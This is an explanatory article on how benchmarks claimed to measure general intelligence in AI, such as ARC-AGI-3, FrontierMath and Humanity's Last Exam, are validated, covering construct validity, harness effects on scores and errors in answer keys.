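# How benchmarks for general intelligence in AI are validated before their results are trusted

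## From a score to a claim about general intelligence

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a system's performance on them. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and outsiders use them to compare models. Most benchmarks cover a single skill, such as writing code or recognising images. People build or interpret a few as measures of general intelligence, the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems of many kinds. The best known of these are the ARC-AGI series, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn every skill that people can learn, using no more resources than they do.

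A score on one of these tests measures how a system did on certain tasks on a certain day. The much broader claim that the system has more general ability than its predecessors, or as much as a person, depends on a chain of assumptions, and someone has to check each one.

### How a run works

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes the basic procedure. The tester gives a system inputs for which the desired outcome is known, then scores its responses. Other ways to evaluate a machine include asking human judges or letting two systems play each other, but a benchmark is easy to repeat and the same for everyone.

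Each question, puzzle or game in the set is an item. The answer key is the set of stored answers or checking programs that the tester uses to mark the responses. The harness is the software between the items and the model, and it determines what the model sees, what it remembers from one step to the next and which tools it has.

*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes how the research group Epoch AI tests a model on FrontierMath, its set of hard mathematics problems. The testing software sends the model one problem and a page of instructions. The model can reason at length and write Python code, which the software runs for up to 30 seconds at a time before returning whatever the code printed. To answer, the model submits a short Python function that returns its solution. If the exchange reaches 660,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the software forces the model to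 submit an answer, and at 1,000,000 tokens it ends the conversation. The score is the share of problems answered correctly, with missing answers counted as wrong.

People chose nearly everything described in that paragraph. The same model would probably get a different score on the same problems with a tenth of the tokens or without Python.

### Tests built for general intelligence, and tests read that way

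François Chollet, then at Google, built the first ARC-AGI test, ARC-AGI-1, to measure general intelligence directly. Each item shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, drawing the result from scratch. In one item, a diagonal line rebounds when it hits a red obstacle, and the test-taker must continue the line correctly. Chollet's original rules allowed three tries, and one wrong cell in the final grid meant failure. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of what high scores on the test mean, reports that leading models had come close to the maximum by September 2026.

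*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the coloured grids and made the rules harder to combine. In one item, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that matches its shape. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the still pictures with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In the game vc33, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth about 50. The score depends on how many actions an AI system needs compared with people who are also new to the game.

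FrontierMath contains 338 problems written by mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. Epoch AI sorts 295 of them into Tiers 1 to 3 and puts the 43 hardest in Tier 4. One of the easier public examples, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, is to count the nonzero solutions to x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 over a finite field with 5¹⁸ elements, treating solutions that differ only by a scaling factor as one. The answer is 5¹⁸ + 6·5⁹ + 1, or 3,814,708,984,376, which a solver is unlikely to guess.

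*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a very hard university exam. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, collected from nearly 1,000 contributors. One question describes a small oval bone embedded near the attachment of a hummingbird's tail muscle, and the answer is the number of paired tendons the bone supports. Answers are short, and a second language model checks whether each one matches the key.

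Neither of these last two tests is based on a theory of general intelligence. Phan and colleagues write that high accuracy on theirs would show expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions but would not alone suggest AGI. People still treat high benchmark scores as evidence of general intelligence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model was released in September 2026, introduced it as the most intelligent model in the world and cited, within a few lines, scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

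### The premises between the score and the claim

Inferring general intelligence from a machine's test score requires an explicit argument. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it. Chollet points out that this reasoning fails for machines, because engineers can give a chess program its skill by writing in their own knowledge or by providing enormous amounts of practice. The program's performance may then reflect the engineers' intelligence.

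Suppose system S scored X on a benchmark, and someone concludes that S has more general ability than earlier systems, or as much as people have. The conclusion rests on eight premises:

1. The test measures the construct, meaning the ability that its designers are after and that nobody can observe directly.
2. The items make sense and the answer key is right.
3. The comparison with people is fair.
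4. The marking is right, and the total means what readers take it to mean.
5. The items were new to S.
6. The conditions of the run were suitable for the claim.
7. Nobody picked the reported run for its luck.
8. Outsiders can check whoever reports the score.

If one of these is false, the claim can be wrong even though the score is correct, as GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 shows. The ARC Prize foundation reports results on this benchmark under two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other uses features designed by the model's developer, such as preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with the other. But the comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8%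 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness, as the technology news site TNW recounts in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW had published the same mismatch in its own launch coverage. With the standard harness for both models, the gap is about 55 points instead of 92, which is still a very large jump but smaller than the comparison suggested.

It can be hard to tell which premise has failed. When OpenAI announced in late 2024 that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, expected it to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 essay by a former Olympiad medallist, reports that the smaller o3-mini scored 32% in OpenAI's own test, yet as far as the writer knew it could not solve a single recent Olympiad problem.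 The essay's main explanation concerns the construct. FrontierMath accepts only answers that a program can check, such as a number or a matrix, while the Olympiad requires proofs, and the two may call for different skills. In reply, Glazer pointed to the test conditions, since OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than any outside user could. The public version scored 11% in Epoch AI's own test. Either explanation would account for the disappointing results, and both probably contributed.

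The episode no longer reflects what AI models can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions in passing that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem, by July 2026. But the same reasoning mistake would be just as easy to make with a newer model and a newer test.

A false premise can also make a system look less capable than it is. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam and could confirm only 641 without changes. They corrected 1,170 and left 689 as uncertain. Seven leading models then scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised version, so the faulty questions had been hiding some of their ability. Prior exposure to a test usually raises scores instead. While solving an ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3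 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. This is ARC's own colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that ARC data must be well represented in the model. Gemini had evidently seen this type of puzzle before, even if this particular one was new to it.

Readers sometimes misinterpret a valid score. ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency by squaring the ratio of human actions to AI actions. A system that finished every level of every game but used twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25%, which a reader could easily take to mean that it had failed three games out of four. The statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 is also easy to misread. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it. This shows that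 some people can finish each game, but not that an ordinary person would finish them all.

Luck matters more when a test is short. Two of the 43 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 are public, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the other 41, so each is worth about 2.4 percentage points. A developer who ran the test several times and published the best result could gain a few points without improving the model. Readers couldn't tell unless someone independent had run the test or could inspect the records. Evaluators may also be only partly independent of developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI discloses.

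High confidence in each of the eight premises can still leave little confidence in the claim that depends on them all. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true and the chances were independent, all eight would hold only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The real chances are neither equal nor independent, because several premises can depend on how careful the organiser is. Not every failure would invalidate the claim, since a few bad answer keys might move a score by only a point.

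Smaller claims need fewer of the premises. The claim that one model beat another on the same items in the same harness doesn't require a definition of general intelligence. It also doesn't require a fair comparison with people, unless the scoring formula itself compares models with people, as in ARC-AGI-3.

### Reliability and validity

Two ideas from psychological testing, reliability and validity, help sort the possible failures. A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

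Suppose a bus company hires drivers based on a 40-question quiz about road signs. An applicant takes it on three different mornings and scores 37, 38 and 37. The quiz is reliable, but however often she repeats it, the company won't learn whether she can steer a bus round a tight corner. Now suppose an examiner scores her driving instead. She gets 60 out of 100 in rush hour and 85 on a quiet Sunday. This test is much closer to the job, but her scores vary so much that the company can't learn much from a single drive.

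The driving test is fairly easy to fix by using the same route and hour each time or averaging several drives, but repetition doesn't help with the quiz. Similarly, running an AI benchmark more times can show how much of a score was luck, though ARC Prize chooses to report a single run instead of an average. Even if many runs gave the same score, that wouldn't show whether the puzzles have anything to do with general intelligence.

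Chollet argues that a benchmark should be reliable and valid. For reliability, different researchers who test the same system independently should reach the same conclusions, and any random element in the test should make no meaningful difference. For validity, the designers should collect data on how well benchmark scores predict performance on many different tasks outside the test. His own benchmark did not meet the validity standard when he published it, and he listed "test validity is not established" among its weaknesses. To address this, he proposed large statistical studies of human test-takers and, once machines could solve the puzzles, a check on whether those machines were also useful for anything else.

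## Whether the test measures general intelligence

Psychologists can't measure traits like openness or intelligence directly, so they infer them from answers to questions and then have to defend the inference. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out how to do that. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. It defines a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its scores provide evidence for claims about the ability behind them.

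A test can be valid for one claim and not for another. FrontierMath scores, for example, are better evidence of how well a model finds numerical answers than of how well it writes proofs.

### Four kinds of evidence

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) classifies the evidence for tests of AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. The same kinds of evidence apply to an intelligence test.

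The items should cover the whole ability (content validity), including the parts that are hard to mark. Designers of an intelligence test for AI would have to say what general intelligence includes and then draw items from all of it. A large number of items doesn't guarantee this coverage. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, sorted by the model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. More than 60% of the relevant coverage went to models' tendency to make things up, and none went to self-replication or evading human oversight.

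Scores should also agree with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity). ARC Prize's *Results* page lists nine models, dated between 7 October and 17 November 2026, with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The models rank in nearly the same order on both tests, and the rank correlation works out at 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order). The scores themselves can differ widely. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while the four leading models scored above 90% on both. The similar order is encouraging, but the same organisation built both tests, so agreement with another organisation's test of adapting to new problems would be more convincing.

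A valid score should predict something outside the test. Psychologists call this predictive validity, a form of criterion validity. Researchers could record the scores of a few dozen models, then see which models learn a company's unfamiliar software fastest. If the scores predicted this no better than the models' release dates did, the test would have given the company no useful information.

Finally, scores should track unrelated abilities less closely than related ones (discriminant validity). Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics tests. If models' results on one matched their results on a history quiz as closely as they matched the other mathematics test, nobody could say that the mathematics tests measured mathematical ability in particular. This requirement is hard to apply to general intelligence,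 which should help with nearly every task. A test of general intelligence has to rule out other reasons a system might do well on many tasks, such as having more parameters or more practice on similar puzzles.

### What benchmark designers provide

Bean and colleagues checked how often designers supply such evidence. They collected 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each.

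Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. About a third compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

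The 53.4% figure is generous, because a paper could qualify by arguing that its tasks resembled real work, without showing that its scores predicted anything. The percentages are also approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review stopped at 2024, so it doesn't cover Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3.

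Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

1. Define the ability, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks demand a particular output format, which a model can get wrong even if it knows the answer.
3. Choose items that represent the full range of tasks. The AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so results on it may not carry over to larger numbers.
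4. State the limitations of any reused questions.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by holding some items back.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors, to find out whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Justify the test's validity, from the definition through the tasks to the scoring.

They apply these to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and conclude that it is generally a valid measure of performance on school mathematics. They are less convinced that it tests logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has separated the two.

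ARC Prize has followed the advice about errors. In May 2026, its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 game replays and the models' written reasoning. The two models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The replays can show whether a model never worked out the rules or worked them out and then lost track of the board, which scores that low can't show.

### Estimating validity from scores

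Kearns, who also worked on the review, has tried to estimate construct validity statistically. The method starts from the latent factor model, which psychologists use to analyse human test results:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on many tests, and f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities. L is a table of numbers, called loadings, for how much each ability contributes to each score. The errors in e are specific to individual tests, such as those caused by confusing instructions. A computer estimates these quantities from the scores of many models. If two mathematics tests load heavily on one ability and a geography test barely does, that is evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity.

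Language models complicate this in a way that people don't. Larger models do better at almost everything, so the analysis may find one big ability that is really just size. Kearns thinks this happened to David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who analysed 591 models in 2024. They found a single factor behind all the scores and named it "artificial general ability". Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly:

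f = w log n + u

Here, n is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), w is how fast each ability grows with size, and u is whatever size doesn't explain. Kearns also transforms the scores to fit an S-shaped curve, which starts at the level of random guessing and flattens near 100%.

Kearns fitted several versions of a factor model to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions, covering tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. In the standard version, a single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In the structured version, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that model size created the illusion of a general factor.

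The thesis's figures don't fully support that conclusion. A version of the analysis that included the S-curve but not size divided the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. In a separate check, Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, and the average correlation between tests fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Something besides the number of parameters makes the same models do well on many tests. It could be general ability or better training data.

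Kearns also tested prediction by hiding each set of questions in turn and estimating the best AI models' scores on it. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, against 1.473 for the leading rival method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one set of questions. The approach is promising, but it hasn't been shown to predict better than earlier methods.

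Factor analysis would be hard to apply to ARC-AGI-3 because it needs results from many AI models. An earlier analysis with only 29 models fit the data poorly, and ARC-AGI-3 is unlikely to get thousands of entries because testing a single leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Caban takes a rougher approach and multiplies the shares of validity that each stage of a test preserves. If writing the tasks loses 30% of the valid signal, simulating the users loses 20% and judging the results loses 25%, the test retains at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and couldn't quantify the loss from judging for the five benchmark configurations in the paper.

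### Three definitions of general intelligence

No statistical method can say what a test of general intelligence ought to measure. Researchers have proposed at least three quite different answers.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skills it already has, such as a chess program's skill at chess, don't count as intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 follows the same idea and divides intelligence into exploring, modelling how the world works, finding a goal, and planning.

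Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, care about breadth instead. Their AGI would match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from about a century of human test data. It gives ten areas worth 10 points each:

- general knowledge
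- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

The total depends heavily on how one combines the scores from the ten areas. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and compares different ways of averaging. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric average, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero because one score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.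 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related objection that, although psychologists fixed the underlying theory, whoever applies it to AI still chooses the weights, adapts the human tests and decides what memory aids to allow.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Google DeepMind's framework, also lists ten faculties, but they include attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking). Each faculty would be tested with several kinds of hidden task, and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks. The result would be a profile, with no total score, showing what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues argue that a system below the human median on even one faculty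 has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real work.

Burnell and colleagues write that earlier efforts, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own framework is so far mostly a plan. They describe their choice of ten faculties as a hypothesis, and they found few good tests for attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build such tests.

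The same system can score very differently under these definitions. Suppose a program learns any new grid game as quickly as a person does, but can't read a sentence, understand speech or remember what happened yesterday. It would score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, so the program would earn at most 10 points out of 100 for this skill, plus perhaps a few for handling images. Its DeepMind profile would have one or two high scores and a very low one for social cognition.

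Suppose a program scores zero on induction (finding the rule behind what it sees) and adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from feedback), but gets full marks on everything else in Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring system. Induction is worth 4 points and adaptation 1, so its total is 95%. It might still fail to finish a single ARC-AGI-3 game, because the games depend on those two skills.

Which of two programs is more intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence, so better measurement wouldn't settle it. Anyone who says that a benchmark shows general intelligence has to say which definition they are using.

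### The argument for ARC-AGI

The case for reading ARC-AGI-3 as a test of general intelligence has six steps, which the foundation mostly sets out in *ARC-AGI-3*:

1. People with no special preparation can solve the games.
2. The games require only basic knowledge that people share, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols.
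3. Each game is new. It differs from existing video games and from the rest of the set.
4. The official results are for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test.
5. A system that succeeds must therefore have worked out the rules during play.
6. A system that can do this in new games can adapt to new tasks in general.

The foundation did a lot to make sure that the steps in the argument about the games were true. For example, it checked whether two games were distinct by looking for one program that could solve both. If that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

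The last step, from a high score to general intelligence, has much less support. The foundation's founders sometimes claim less than this themselves. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the series as a measure of generalising from a few examples on new tasks, which it calls "a core aspect of intelligence". One could accept this description without accepting that a high score shows general intelligence.

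The main evidence for the last step is historical. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and for about five years language models grew much larger without getting good at it. Then OpenAI released o1 and announced o3, models that reason at length before answering, and scores rose sharply. According to the foundation, ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to show this change precisely. Useful coding agents followed, which the foundation takes as a sign that its tests had detected something important.

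ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard through five years of scaling until a new kind of model did well on it, so it was clearly sensitive to something that most tests missed. But this is one episode, interpreted afterwards. ARC-AGI-1 was also not quite the only test to show a big jump, since o3 made one on FrontierMath, where its score of 25% was announced in the same period. To test predictive validity properly, researchers would need to use many models and state in advance what their scores should predict.

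The foundation credits ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with measuring the progress of AI reasoning up to late 2025, but it also believes that leading models had become overfitted to both tests, deliberately or not, perhaps by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. If so, some of the rise in scores came from practice, and the scores don't measure reasoning alone.

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize made one clear prediction, that AI systems would still need more actions than people even when they solved a game. This proved wrong when GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level. ARC Prize now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

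Astra's replays provide better evidence than the history does. The model kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, how the mechanisms worked and which moves to make next. This looks like the modelling and planning the test is supposed to require, and a system that won by trying moves at random would have had no use for such notes. The notes support the claim that Astra worked out the rules during play, but they don't show that it could do the same outside a game.

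### Objections to the argument

The most obvious objection is that the games are narrow. Everything happens on one grid in 16 colours, and the player has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. A new employee, by contrast, must handle vague instructions, other people's moods and mistakes that nobody notices for weeks.

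The foundation concedes much of this in its report on Astra, where it says that the test has a tightly bounded scope and doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The narrowness is partly deliberate. The foundation made the games turn-based and the controls simple so that a failure would reflect poor reasoning rather than poor eyesight or slow reflexes. This fits the second recommendation of Bean and colleagues, to measure only the ability in question, which conflicts with their third, to represent the full range of tasks. Noise, other people and long delays would make the games more realistic, but would also make it harder to tell why a system had failed.

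A more specific gap is in goal-setting, one of the four components the foundation lists for the test. The foundation describes it as choosing what to aim for, based partly on the player's own drive. In the games, though, a designer has already chosen the goal and hidden it, and the player has to guess what it is. That is a real skill, but a system could be excellent at it and still be unable to choose what to work on when nobody has set a goal.

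The test also measures efficiency more narrowly than the foundation's definition of AGI, which requires learning as efficiently as a person. The foundation acknowledges that time, computation and data are all resources, but the score counts only actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 hidden games, or roughly $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. It argues that the number of actions shows how much experience a player needed, which most benchmarks ignore, and it reports the dollar cost separately, next to the score. That is reasonable, but it means Astra is as efficient as a human when efficiency is measured in actions and not when it is measured in dollars.

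The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a test that measures general ability in people may not measure it in machines. Someone who learns an unfamiliar game quickly can usually learn other things quickly too, so doing well at the game is evidence of wider ability. Kearns argues that neither theories of human ability nor the tests built on them can be applied to language models without distortion. Ilić and Gignac's study gives some support for this, because their first attempt to sort the models' scores into the human abilities of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory didn't produce an acceptable fit. The same objection applies to the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is based on that theory.

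The foundation wrote in April 2026 that reasoning models do well in a field only if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on their answers, and that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way. ARC-AGI-3 games give exact feedback, because a level ends when the player has won. Success in them might therefore not extend to work where nobody can say exactly what counts as a right answer. The foundation was describing earlier models, which scored below 1% on the games, and it regards Astra as a step change. Only tests outside the games can show whether Astra has the same limitation.

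### What the foundation claims

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this when Astra saturated it, calling the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but saying that it was not claiming Astra is AGI. OpenAI, however, declared the AGI era on the basis of Astra's 99.9% score, according to TNW.

The ARC Prize Foundation replaces each ARC-AGI test once machines can pass it, which invites the complaint that it keeps changing the standard. The foundation answers that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, which changes as AI improves. ARC-AGI-3 added exploration and hidden goals after models had learned to solve the static puzzles in earlier versions. For the next version, the foundation is considering testing open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

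On this view, a failure is stronger evidence than a success. If ordinary people can learn a task quickly and a system can't, the system is not yet AGI by the foundation's definition, however well it does elsewhere. If the system can, it may still lack an ability that the test doesn't measure. The reasoning about failure holds only if the system failed because it lacked the ability being tested, whereas Astra scored lower with the standard harness mostly because its earlier reasoning was lost between moves.

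## Whether the questions and answer keys are correct

A model may fail an item because the question is unclear or the answer key is wrong. Designers usually ask a second expert to review each question before release, but on the hardest tests these reviews have missed many errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath because 42% of the problems in the old one had errors.

### Kinds of fault

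An item can go wrong in at least six ways:

- The key is wrong. A question asks how many primes there are below 100, and the key says 24. There are 25.
- The question leaves out an assumption. A bag holds ten balls, three of them red, and the question asks for the chance of drawing two reds in a row. The answer is 1/15 if the first ball stays out and 9/100 if it goes back.
- The wording is ambiguous. The number of natural numbers smaller than 10 is 9 or 10, depending on whether the author counts zero as one.
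- Several answers are right, and the key has only one. A question asks for a prime between 20 and 30, and the key accepts 23 but not 29.
- The answer is easy to guess. A long calculation ends in 0 or 1, so a model can skip it.
- The checking program rejects correct work. It expects 0.5, and the model submits 1/2.

Guessable answers raise scores, while the other faults mostly lower them because correct answers get no credit. FrontierMath's designers tried to prevent guessing by asking for large numbers and complicated expressions. But someone who wrote problems for the test says, in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, that the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are.

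Some faults are hard to classify. A question in Humanity's Last Exam concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a draft model proposes the next words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of the proposals the target would accept if the same model did both jobs. The answer in the key was less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 1, as the algorithm implies. They class the original answer as wrong, but it was true of real hardware, so the fault could also be that the question did not specify whether it was about the hardware or the mathematics.

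### FrontierMath

Epoch AI put each FrontierMath problem through blind peer review, in which another mathematician checked the statement and the author's solution. It then had some problems reviewed a second time to estimate how many errors had got through. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting firm Digital Applied, about 1 in 20 problems in these early second reviews needed correcting. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate of the error rate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities, wrong keys and faulty checking programs. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but it assumed an error rate of 10% in that article to be safe.

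The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a few more errors, found in January 2026. One checking program had been marking correct answers wrong. Re-marking the old responses gave GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 credit for one more problem each. A second problem had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI corrected it and gave it again to every model that had scored above 10%. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. The private part of Tier 4 had 48 problems at the time, so the two corrections together could change a model's score by about four percentage points. One of the public problems also had a mistake. Several models had correctly solved it as written, but it wasn't the problem its author had meant to set.

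On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were right, but it wanted people to go through them thoroughly before it published new scores. Version 2 followed on 12 June:

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems left | Share with errors |
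|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The hardest problems were more difficult to repair, though they were no more likely to have errors. Epoch AI dropped 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers.

The early estimate was far off. If 42% of problems are faulty, a random 20 should include about eight faulty ones, and the chance of getting one or none is about 1 in 3,500, so bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch AI may have used a stricter definition of an error in 2026, and the set had grown in the meantime, but the early reviewers probably also missed many errors. Small slips are easy to miss when a solution looks plausible. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, which fits the format of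 the test. A marker can forgive a miscounted case near the end of a proof, but the same miscount makes the answer key useless when the answer is a single twelve-digit number.

### What the corrections did to FrontierMath scores

Epoch AI reports that all scores rose on version 2 of FrontierMath, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. On the old version, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* had reported record scores for GPT-5.4 Pro of 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4.

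A simple model shows why scores can rise so much without changing the order. Suppose a share f of the items is faulty and every model fails all of those. A model that solves a share s of the sound items then scores

(1 − f) × s

With f at 42%, a perfect model would score 58%, and a real lead of 10 points would look like a lead of about 6, though the ranking wouldn't change. On the same assumption, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 would mean that it solved about 87% of the sound problems. The true figure is probably lower, since a model can sometimes match the key of a faulty problem, for instance by guessing what the author meant. Still, many of the problems it was marked wrong on were faulty, so the 50% overstated how much of the test was left to solve.

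The old version's rankings are still a fair guide to which model is better, which may be all most readers want to know. Its scores are less useful for judging how much mathematics a model can do, how close a test is to saturation or how fast models are improving. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% and Fable 5's 87% come from different versions of the test, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the models alone.

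The corrected problems probably don't explain all of GPT-5.5's improvement on Tier 4. Digital Applied reports that the model's score rose from about 35% on the old version to 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. But 35% of the 48 old private problems is about 17, and removing seven problems that the model had failed would raise its score only to 17 out of 41, or 41%. To reach 72.5%, it would need 12 or 13 more correct answers, and Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in the whole tier. The corrections could explain nearly all of the rise only if GPT-5.5 had failed every faulty version and then solved every corrected one. Luck or some difference between the two runs probably contributed.

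The errors also affect how to interpret older research on the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs by various models and found that at least one run had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. It gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, all of which failed. After the audit, it seems likely that many of the 125 unsolved problems had wrong keys or faulty statements. If so, more tries at those problems wouldn't have helped, and the failures are weaker evidence of the models' limits than they first seemed.

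### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam collected questions through an open competition with a $500,000 prize pool. The submission website first tested each question on several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed it, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered it correctly, since that model might have guessed. Phan and colleagues report more than 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions passed. Experts with graduate degrees reviewed these, and then the organisers and a second group of reviewers chose the final set. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

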